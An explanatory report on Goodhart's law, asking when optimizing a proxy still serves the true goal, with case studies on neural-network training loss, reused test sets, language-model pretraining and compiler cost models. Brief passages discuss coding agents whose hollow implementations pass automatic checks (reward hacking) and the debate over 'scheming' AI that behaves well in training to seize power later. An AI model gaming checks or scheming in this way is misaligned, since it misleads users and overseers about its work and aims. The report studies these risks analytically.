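# When Optimizing a Proxy Works: Evidence For and Against the Claim That Most Proxies Fail Under Strong Optimization

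## The claim that most proxies fail under strong optimization

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they actually want (the true goal), which is hard or costly to measure directly. Schools use exam scores as a proxy for learning, and companies that train AI systems use numerical scores as a proxy for good behavior. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Writers who argue about the risks of advanced AI often go further and claim that most or all proxies diverge from the true goal if the optimization is strong enough, so a very capable system pursuing almost any measurable objective would produce results that nobody wanted. This report calls that view Goodhart pessimism.

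Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar city wants a good dinner. They can't taste the dinners in advance, so they choose a restaurant by its average star rating on a review site. The good dinner is the true goal and the rating is the proxy. Optimization strength is how far the search moves the outcome from what would have happened without it. Walking into the first open restaurant involves no optimization, comparing the ratings of three restaurants on the same street is weak optimization, and sorting all five thousand restaurants in the city by rating is much stronger.

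Counting candidates is only one way to measure optimization strength. For a chess program, it is more natural to count how many moves ahead the program searches, and for a language model in training, to measure how far its behavior has drifted from where it started. There is no obvious way to convert between these measures, so the meaning of "strong" is unclear when people compare fields.

### Goodhart's remark and its later wordings

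In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. Economists can measure money in several ways, and each bank chose the measure whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law: a statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse" once they put pressure on it in order to control something.

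Goodhart did not mean his law as a theorem. In his own encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The observation was still fairly good. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have upset monetary relationships anyway, but by his account the breakdowns were most extreme in the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets. Chance could explain part of that, since whoever picks the steadiest of several noisy relationships picks partly on luck. But chance alone would only make the chosen quantity about as unsteady as the others, not the worst of them.

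The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) describes her sentence as a shorter and more general restatement of Goodhart's, following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’* (put online by the publisher in 2009), concerned the auditing of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects the sentence with exam performance. Strathern's version omits Goodhart's "will tend to" and his restriction to statistical regularities.

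Both sentences are about the measure, not about harm, and a measure can get worse while the thing it measured improves. If every pupil learns to pass an exam that used to separate strong pupils from weak ones, the exam has become a worse measure, but the pupils may well know more than before.

Goodhart's original wording is too broad if taken literally, even as a statement about measures. An anonymous blog post, *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), gives hand-washing as a counterexample. People who wash their hands more catch fewer infections, and this relationship still holds when a government promotes hand-washing. The post is no authority on epidemiology, but its logic is sound, because germs do not adapt to public health campaigns the way banks and borrowers adapt to monetary policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, reads the law as covering only regularities that are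 real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. On that reading, the law does not cover hand-washing, and it might not cover many engineering proxies that rest on physics.

### Four ways for a proxy to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the standard taxonomy. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in the example of the visitor looking for dinner.

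- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. The top-rated restaurant probably has a good kitchen and probably also had lucky reviews.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A rating of 4.5 may reliably beat 3.5, while a perfect 5.0 turns up only at places with four reviews.
- *Causal*: the person doing the optimizing acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that cuts its link with the goal. A visitor who posts twenty glowing reviews of the nearest café raises its rating and eats the same dinner.
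- *Adversarial*: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy. Owners who know that visitors sort by rating buy reviews.

These effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of the effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they consider the problem especially critical in AI.

Later writers use the four names loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to AI systems that write software, defines the extremal case as one where more optimization past some threshold makes the outcome worse. Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the relationship between proxy and goal changes. The newer paper classifies as extremal 2,243 recorded runs in which an agent's hollow implementation passed the automatic check. A user given a hollow program certainly lacks a working one, but whether they are worse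 off than before the agent started probably depends on whether they notice the problem.

### Shortfall and reversal

People use "fail" for two different outcomes. In a shortfall, the true goal ends below the best achievable level, though it may still have improved a great deal. In a reversal, it ends below where it stood before anyone optimized the proxy. For example, a visitor looking for a good dinner has a shortfall if they get the eighth-best dinner in the city, which is still a very good result. They have a reversal if they get food poisoning.

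Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional mechanism cannot be avoided with any inexact measure, yet in their simple model, where the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy value still raises the expected value of the goal. For example, suppose that restaurant quality and the noise in the ratings are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. On average, half of any restaurant's rating is then quality and half is noise.

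| Restaurants compared | Expected quality of the top-rated one | Expected quality of the truly best one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the two columns roughly doubles as the search grows from ten restaurants to a thousand. The visitor's dinner still keeps getting better, so there is no point at which a visitor who trusts the ratings should have stopped looking. The rating has become a poor measure by Strathern's standard, because it overstates quality by a factor of two and the absolute error keeps growing, but it still works as a target for optimization.

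Pessimists worry about a worse outcome than this. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, according to which effectively optimizing a proxy makes results on the true goal worse, and eventually much worse than if nobody had optimized at all. He based this on overfitting, where a program keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, and he considered the pattern extremely general in machine learning. He also recognized that selection for noise cannot explain it, because noise accounts for a widening gap between proxy and goal but not for a decline in results on the goal.

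Over-optimization is the stage between shortfall and reversal, and it begins when the true goal starts to fall while the proxy still rises. The goal may still be far above its starting point then, so over-optimization can be a reason to stop earlier even when optimizing was better than not optimizing at all. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes. Further optimization remains useful under "benign" Goodhart, becomes useless under "weak" Goodhart, and lowers the expected value of the goal under "strong" Goodhart. Which regime applies depends on how the extremes of the proxy's error compare with the extremes of the goal. "Strong" Goodhart means over-optimization, which is a milder condition than Sohl-Dickstein's, in which the goal also falls below its starting point.

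Knowing the mechanisms of proxy failure does not settle which outcome to expect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is largely about how things could go wrong, but it warns against concluding from the mechanisms alone that all proxies turn harmful, or that optimizing harder must make results on the true goal worse.

### What "most proxies fail" could mean

The claim that most proxies fail under strong optimization is true but uninteresting if "fail" means falling short of perfection, because nearly every inexact proxy does. The interesting claim is that strong optimization leads to reversal, or at least to over-optimization severe enough to threaten reversal. People mean at least three different things by this claim, and a working proxy has different implications for each.

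One version of the claim is that every proxy fails at some strength of optimization. A proxy that works under heavy optimization doesn't refute this version, because it may still fail under stronger optimization. It refutes only the claim that every proxy fails at that particular strength. Even many successes at ordinary strengths wouldn't refute this version, so it is compatible with most evidence. It is also rather uninformative, because it doesn't specify how strong the optimization must be before a proxy fails.

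Some cases can still count against the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a proxy that is just a rescaled copy of the goal ranks all the options identically, as a Fahrenheit thermometer ranks days in the same order as a Celsius one. They also show that if the proxy's error never exceeds ε for any available option, then the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however strong the search. This is because the chosen option can be overrated by at most ε and the best option underrated by at most ε. The condition is demanding, because it has to hold even for the strange options that only a powerful search would find. An exhaustive search can also show that a proxy works for a fixed set of options. If a visitor compares the ratings of every restaurant in the city and the top-rated one serves a good dinner, the rating has held up under the strongest search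 possible there. The pessimist can reply that a cleverer optimizer would add options, say by opening new restaurants designed to please reviewers.

A second version of the claim is that, at a given strength of optimization, most conceivable proxies fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most developed recent argument of this kind. It describes conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that scores an agent only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Catastrophe here means performance below a threshold no higher than the value of the designer's starting point, so the designer ends up worse off than at the start. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want.

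A working proxy is weak evidence against the claim that most proxies fail under strong optimization, because designers do not choose proxies at random. Even if only one in a billion conceivable proxies were good, competent engineers might still find one every time, just as people write sentences even though almost no random string of letters is one. A success does show that someone could find an exception with the knowledge available.

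A deeper problem is that "most conceivable proxies" has no meaning until someone specifies how to sample them. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this kind of problem by asking how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line from edge to edge) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is one third if the chord's two endpoints are picked at random on the edge. It is one half if we pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. It is one quarter if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. All three answers are correct because "a random chord" could refer to any of these procedures.

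"A random proxy" is no better defined. Someone might sample uniformly from all the ways of assigning scores to outcomes, favor scoring rules with short descriptions, or train scoring programs on human judgments and sample from those. The share of failures could differ enormously between these procedures, and only the last resembles anything that engineers do. A pessimist could fairly reply that almost any sampling procedure will yield few proxies that serve human wishes unless it already contains a lot of information about them. That seems right, but the question then becomes how much information real design processes put in. Marklund and colleagues take roughly this approach, measuring how many bits a proxy carries about the true goal instead of counting proxies. Their model still makes an assumption about sampling, because it treats the true goal and the environment as random draws, but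 that assumption is easier to inspect.

The third version of the claim is that most proxies people actually use fail when someone optimizes them hard. This is an empirical claim, so every working or broken proxy is evidence, but a fair sample is hard to get. Engineers abandon proxies that break, so those still in daily use tend to be the ones that worked. Spectacular failures get retold for decades, while successes, such as a cost estimate that proved adequate, rarely get written up. Manheim and Garrabrant, for example, repeat a story they call "supposed", in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A list of cases from either side can show that proxies can succeed or fail, and under what conditions, but not what percentage of them fail.

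### The argument from routine success

People routinely optimize proxies, often very hard, and mostly get what they wanted, which is evidence against Goodhart pessimism. Engineers train neural networks to minimize a numerical error, tune code against estimates of how fast it will run, build chess programs that search for positions with a high computed score, and shape wings to reduce a calculated drag. In each case, the computer optimizes a proxy rather than the true goal. Two years before the taxonomy, Manheim's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (Ribbonfarm, 2016) acknowledged that the rules people build on metrics "can often be pretty effective".

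If most proxies failed under strong optimization, reversals should be common in fields that rely on optimizing proxies with enormous computing power. They appear not to be, so either the claim is false or it needs a qualification that its users seldom state. This argument bears directly on the claim that most proxies in actual use fail, and more weakly on the claim that most conceivable proxies do. It does not address the claim that every proxy eventually fails.

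Pessimists have three compatible replies. The first is that the optimization in these cases, however many candidates the computer tries, is weak compared with what a much more capable system could apply. Marklund and colleagues' theory is consistent with this. They find that constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes, so their model predicts success at moderate strength.

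Another reply is that a proxy may work because the search stays within the proxy's range of validity, the set of situations in which someone has shown that it tracks the true goal. For example, a drag calculation may be trustworthy for shapes that resemble ordinary wings, and the designers may never let the search consider other shapes. The proxy's success is then little evidence of how it would perform outside that range.

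The remaining reply is that people keep correcting the proxy. Engineers put the winning design in a wind tunnel, time the tuned program on a real machine, and play the chess program against opponents. These ground-truth checks measure the true goal or something much closer to it than the proxy. When a check goes badly, the engineers repair the proxy or discard the design or program it selected. On this account, proxies succeed together with their repairs, and the record doesn't show that a proxy would work if someone set it in advance and then left it alone.

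## Training loss in neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one to read handwritten digits, engineers give it thousands of labeled images and compute the training loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

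Nobody needs a program that reads those particular images, since the engineers already have the labels. They want it to read new digits. If h is the network and each of the n training examples is an image x with its label y, training minimizes the average loss over these examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The true goal is a low expected loss, E[ℓ(h(x), y)], on a new example from the same source. Engineers can't compute that expectation, so they measure the network's error on labeled examples held out of training. This held-out error is the usual ground-truth check on training loss. It is still a proxy, because the digits a post office scans next year may look different from those in the dataset.

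Training loss is a good first case because the optimization often goes as far as it can. Many networks end up with no errors on their training examples, so even a much better optimizer could not get more of them right. Overfitting to training examples is also the basis of Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law.

### Perfect fits and double descent

Statistics textbooks long treated a perfect fit as a bad sign. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, even if their heights are pure noise, and it often swings wildly between them. Classical theory therefore predicts that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model gets more parameters. The error first falls because the model can express more of the real pattern, then rises because the model also fits noise in the sample. The theory implies that a network with more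 parameters than data points will memorize its examples and fail on new ones.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns, so they could add parameters step by step and compute the best fit each time. Well below 10,000 parameters, the error on new images followed the U. At 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training image, it could not tell new digits apart. Beyond that point the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. They called this pattern double descent, and also found it in two-layer networks where both layers learn and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

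Their explanation is that having more parameters lets the training procedure pick a smoother perfect fit. With as many parameters as data points, there is generally only one perfect fit, and it needs huge coefficients. With more parameters there are infinitely many, and the procedure in this experiment picked the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. In an illustration with ten data points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 to about 159 as the number of features rose from 40 to 4,000. SGD may also tend toward small coefficients in ordinary networks, but this is a conjecture.

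The horizontal axis of a double descent curve counts parameters, so the curve shows the effect of model size, though it is easy to misread as a result about optimization strength. Every model from the peak onward has an essentially perfect score on the proxy, yet predictions were useless at one size and excellent at another, so no one could have distinguished the good models from the bad ones by training loss alone.

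Belkin and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fit heavily corrupted training labels exactly and still made near-optimal predictions on new data. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. One way to picture it is that each wrong label changes the network's predictions only in a tiny region around that example, where new examples rarely fall.

The classical U may better describe many of the networks people used on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand categories. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet perfectly may take around a billion parameters, and these networks had fewer. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) mentions later work in which researchers question whether double descent is inherent to deep learning. But the classical prediction of memorization and failure doesn't depend on the exact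 shape of the curve, and it was wrong for many networks in everyday use.

### The counting argument for overfitting

This failed prediction has since become an argument in the debate about AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, worries about "scheming" AI systems, which would behave well in training only to gain power later. One of his arguments is that training might well produce a schemer because many different goals could motivate a system to scheme, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific goals.

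In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply to counting arguments with a parody. A network has to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do anything on that data. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and SGD should find one of them. Since SGD usually doesn't, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

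Belrose and Pope's main example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. A function picked at random from these would probably get about one unseen problem in 19,999 right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that get more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for their software to compute. By a rough calculation, it is near one in 10^185,000,000. The counting argument therefore predicts that trained networks should fail on unseen problems, but real networks learn to add. It also predicts that wider networks should do worse, because they can express more bad functions, but in practice they usually do better.

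Neural networks often generalize well even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by adding a second term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on an extra set of examples. On a toy problem with two classes of points in intertwined spirals, they started this procedure from many stages of an ordinary training run and found a network that generalized badly close by every time. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% of new points right, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%. On photographs of house numbers, a network trained with the added term got 28.2% of new images right and a normal one 97.1%, although both were perfect on the training images.

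Huang and colleagues think that ordinary training misses the bad networks because they occupy so little of the parameter space. They measured the "basin" around each network, meaning the region of nearby parameter settings where training loss stays low. For the house numbers, the basins around good networks had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones. A ratio this large is possible because small differences in width multiply across dimensions. A basin that is 10% wider in each of a million directions has about 10^41,000 times the volume.

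The choice of optimizer seems to matter less than the design of the network. Huang and colleagues trained one network with thirteen different optimization methods, and it generalized fairly well with all of them. They also compared a different network with a linear model of similar size. Both classified all 50,000 training images correctly, but the network scored 92% on new images and the linear model 49%. The starting point can matter too. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows how to construct starting points from which SGD reaches a network that fits the training data perfectly but generalizes badly. SGD appears to avoid such networks when it starts from random points.

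Counting gives roughly the right answer here if we count parameter settings instead of functions. Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue this, because they think simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings. The counting argument for overfitting therefore went wrong in choosing what to count, which is also the difficulty with Bertrand's random chords.

Basin volume can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, then compared the sizes of their basins using the loss on a small fraction of the data. Networks trained on little data had larger basins and made much worse predictions. Adding data shrank nearly all basins, but shrank those of bad networks faster, so good networks became relatively easy to find. SGD's preference for large basins therefore helps only if there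 is enough data.

### Carlsmith's reply and the reach of the parody

Carlsmith replied that his counting argument is informal and that he meant it only for cases where we know little about what SGD favors. He accepts that the same reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had tried training networks, and he doesn't think that would have been unreasonable. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about the golf, but that gives us little reason to change our guess about the restaurant.

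Carlsmith thinks SGD's success at avoiding overfitting is evidence about scheming only if someone can name a property that SGD favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer's goals might be simple, so a bias toward simplicity could favor schemers.

I​t seems to me that both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions.

The parody shows that a search won't necessarily find a bad solution, even when the vast majority of solutions are bad. Carlsmith argues that a search that avoids bad solutions in one domain may not avoid them in another.

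An enormous number of networks can achieve a perfect training loss. Some of them are good, and the training procedure usually selects one of those. With many other proxies, the option that people want doesn't get the top score. This would happen with training loss if the people who labeled the digits had mistaken every crossed 7 for a 4. A network that read crossed 7s correctly would then have a higher training loss than one that repeated the mistake. A preference for smooth functions would not fix this, and neither would held-out images labeled by the same people. Random labeling errors can be harmless because they follow no pattern, but this error is consistent, so the network can learn it.

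When two behaviors score equally well in training, a network can also learn the unintended one. One commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The program learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Held-out levels from the original source would not have exposed the problem, since going right worked in all of them. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed it.

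The parody therefore weakens any inference from "most high-scoring solutions are bad" to "the optimizer will find a bad one". It doesn't affect arguments that the highest-scoring solutions are bad, such as the one by Marklund and colleagues.

### Test sets that everyone reuses

Held-out error can be over-optimized too. Thousands of researchers compare their models on the same public test sets, then keep and publish those that score well. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If researchers repeatedly pick the model with the lowest test error, that error will underestimate the model's true error.

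Picking the model with the best test score inflates that score only modestly when the test set is large. Suppose researchers test 1,000 models on 10,000 images each, and every model has a true accuracy of 75%. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3.24 standard deviations too high, or 76.4%. But researchers also design new models in response to earlier scores, which can inflate scores much more. In principle, a researcher who sees exact scores could work out every label in the test set by changing one answer at a time.

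In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured overfitting to the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, after almost ten years of intense research on both. They built new test sets from the original image sources, following the original labeling procedures as closely as they could.

| Test set and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
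| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

All models did worse on the new images, and on ImageNet the drop in accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had mainly been fitting the quirks of the old test sets, the later models should have gained little on the new ones.

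The figure for CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because no model can exceed 100% and the scores on the two test sets have to converge near the top. A probit scale, which Recht and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, stretches out the region near 100%. On that scale, the gain from the weakest to the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the table is almost the same on both test sets, so the progress was real and the result still supports the proxy.

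Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. When they built another ImageNet test set from the images that human labelers had most consistently accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They can't rule out that reuse inflated all models' scores by about the same amount, which would not have changed the ranking.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions. In the four most popular competitions scored on accuracy, one of which drew more than 35,000 submissions, public and private accuracy stayed close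 together. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was only about one percentage point. The few large gaps came from competitions with flawed splits or very small test sets, in one case only 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

The evidence is more mixed when a single team tunes a model automatically. A program tries many settings, such as learning rates, and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set, which is data held out for choosing settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measures how often this search switches to a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already found. About 40% of runs showed at least some of this over-optimization.

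### Next-word loss and useful language models

For language models, the gap between proxy and goal is wider. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. People almost always want the model for something else, such as answering questions, writing programs or following instructions, so even a perfect estimate of its loss on new text would only be a proxy for its usefulness.

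Pretraining loss has worked well as a proxy for capability when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the two corresponded under this condition, even when researchers changed the model's size, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. Two quite different models with the same loss on the same data should therefore have similar abilities.

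Loss becomes harder to interpret when the data changes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code. The models and their answers were the same in both comparisons.

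Lourie and colleagues also reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. The proxy failed on only some of the other 28. Performance got worse on some of these tasks, but on others it improved noisily or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch. A sudden jump is hard to forecast but still benefits users. Some of the irregularity also came from the experimental setup. One task that showed no trend in one set of models showed a clearer trend in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

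Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a clearer case of over-optimization. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave each one a shorter stage of training, called fine-tuning, to teach it to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a standard reasoning test. It performed roughly as well as a version with 1.5 trillion tokens, half as much pretraining.

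Springer and colleagues trace this to the model's growing sensitivity to parameter changes. In much smaller models, they added random noise to the parameters and found that the same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and it is unclear whether it would appear with more. The smaller model that did decline was still much more useful after fine-tuning than an untrained one.

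### What holds training loss in place

The most important safeguard when optimizing training loss is to test the network on fresh data from the same source. This reveals overfitting, because a network that has memorized its training examples does badly on held-out ones. In language-model pretraining, the training data can partly serve as this test. If a model is trained on each passage only once, its loss on a passage just before training on it is already a held-out loss.

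Engineers also use validation data to decide when to stop training. In early stopping, they track the error on the validation set and keep the version of the network from before that error began to rise. This works only if they track the right quantity. In the OLMo-1B case, validation loss on ordinary text would have given the engineers no reason to stop. They would have seen the decline only by fine-tuning several versions and testing the results.

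Reused test sets probably hold up because researchers use them in limited ways. Recht and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Researchers may in effect respond only to clear improvements in the score, which reveals little about individual test examples. The models they submit are also much more alike than all the models they could have built, so there are fewer chances to find one that does well on the test set by luck. Neither limit would stop someone who tried to extract the labels.

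Finally, SGD changes only the network's parameters, so it can't alter the data by relabeling an image or replacing a hard example with an easy one. This rules out the causal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, where the optimizer tampers with the proxy, and there is usually no adversary either. By contrast, a language model that learns from a reward model's scores writes the text that the reward model scores.

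## Compiler cost models and automatically tuned code

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. There are usually many correct translations, and some run much faster than others. The compiler has to choose, for example, whether to reorder instructions or use ones that process several numbers at once. The true goal is a short running time on the user's machine. Unlike a neural network's expected loss, running time can be measured almost directly, by timing the program.

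Compilers can't time every version of a program. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, estimate that there can be billions of ways to implement a single operation on a graphics processor (GPU), and that compiling and running one of them takes a few seconds. At two seconds each, timing a billion versions would take more than sixty years. Compilers therefore rely on a proxy, the running time that a cost model estimates from the code alone.

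### How accurate the predictions are

Many cost models look at basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions without branches in the middle, and predict how many clock cycles a block takes when the processor repeats it many times. The standard test for these models is BHive, a collection of more than 300,000 basic blocks from real software such as databases and compilers. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, used it to compare several predictors:

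- llvm-mca simulates the processor, using data from the widely used compiler LLVM.
- Ithemal is a neural network that learned from measured running times. For one Intel processor design, *Ithemal* (2018) lists about 1.4 million distinct blocks in its dataset.
- uiCA is Abel and Reineke's own simulator. They ran experiments to work out details of Intel's processors that Intel had not documented.
- The baseline is a formula that only counts instructions, memory reads and memory writes.

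Abel and Reineke found problems with BHive's blocks and timings, so they also built a revised version. These are the results for Skylake, an Intel design from 2015:

| Predictor | Average error, original BHive | Kendall's tau, original BHive | Average error, revised BHive | Kendall's tau, revised BHive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 17.2% | 0.77 | 17.3% | 0.72 |
| llvm-mca | 27.9% | 0.78 | 15.6% | 0.73 |
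| Ithemal | 9.5% | 0.85 | 8.3% | 0.82 |
| uiCA | – | – | 0.45% | 0.98 |

Kendall's tau measures how well a predictor orders the blocks from fast to slow. A tau of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no better than chance. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.78 means 89% of pairs of blocks are in the right order.

On the original benchmark, llvm-mca had a much larger average error than the baseline but ordered slightly more pairs correctly. A compiler that chooses between versions of a program needs only their order from fastest to slowest. If a model predicts 20 and 30 milliseconds for two versions that take 10 and 15, both predictions are 100% too high, but the compiler still picks the faster version.

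Small prediction errors can put two versions in the wrong order, but the chosen version will then be only slightly slower than the best one. This holds only if every error is small, as with Sienicki and Sienicki's bound. If no prediction is off by more than 10%, the chosen version is at most about 22% slower than the best one (1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22), but an average error of 10% gives no such guarantee.

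The tau values probably overstate how well the predictors would work in a compiler. Most pairs in BHive are unrelated blocks, and it is easy to predict that a block of thirty instructions takes longer than a block of three. A compiler has to compare versions of the same code, which is harder. Abel and Reineke cite two earlier groups who found that inaccurate cost models often cause compilers to make programs slower.

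The predictors are also valid only for a limited range of code. Abel and Reineke list the usual assumptions, including that the code comes from a compiler or a "reasonably competent, non-adversarial programmer". *AnICA* (2022), which searches for code on which predictors disagree, covers 2,940 kinds of instruction, 68% of which never occur in BHive. Good results on BHive are therefore little evidence of how well these tools handle unusual code. An ordinary compiler rarely produces such code, but a search free to write anything could produce it.

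Almost 20,000 of the original timings measured on Skylake were faster than the processor can physically run, though most by less than 10%. Errors of this size hardly matter when people only use the timings to grade predictors, but they become more dangerous when an optimizer searches for programs with the best timings.

### Predict, measure, retrain

Chen and colleagues built AutoTVM, a system that tunes the programs neural networks use to do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. For example, a program can multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices in different ways and get the same product. It can work through the matrices in many different orders, and it can split them into small tiles that fit in the processor's fast memory, which often saves a lot of time.

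AutoTVM starts without any timings and repeats the following steps:

1. It searches through possible versions and scores them with the cost model, moving mostly toward lower predicted times. In the published settings, 128 searches run in parallel for up to 500 steps each, so the model may score up to 64,000 versions.
2. It selects a batch of 64 versions. Most have very good scores, and a few are random.
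3. It compiles these 64 versions and times them on real hardware.
4. It retrains the cost model on all the timings so far.

AutoTVM uses its cost model to choose which versions of the code to time. When it reaches its limit on timings, it returns the fastest version it has timed, regardless of what the model predicted.

Since only the order matters, Chen and colleagues trained the model to rank programs. If two programs took times cᵢ and cⱼ, and the model gave them scores f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ), the training loss for the pair is

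log(1 + exp(−sign(cᵢ − cⱼ) · (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))))

The ranking loss is small when the slower program has the clearly higher score, and it does not depend on how much slower that program was. In most of the tests, training the model with this loss worked slightly better than training it to predict running times.

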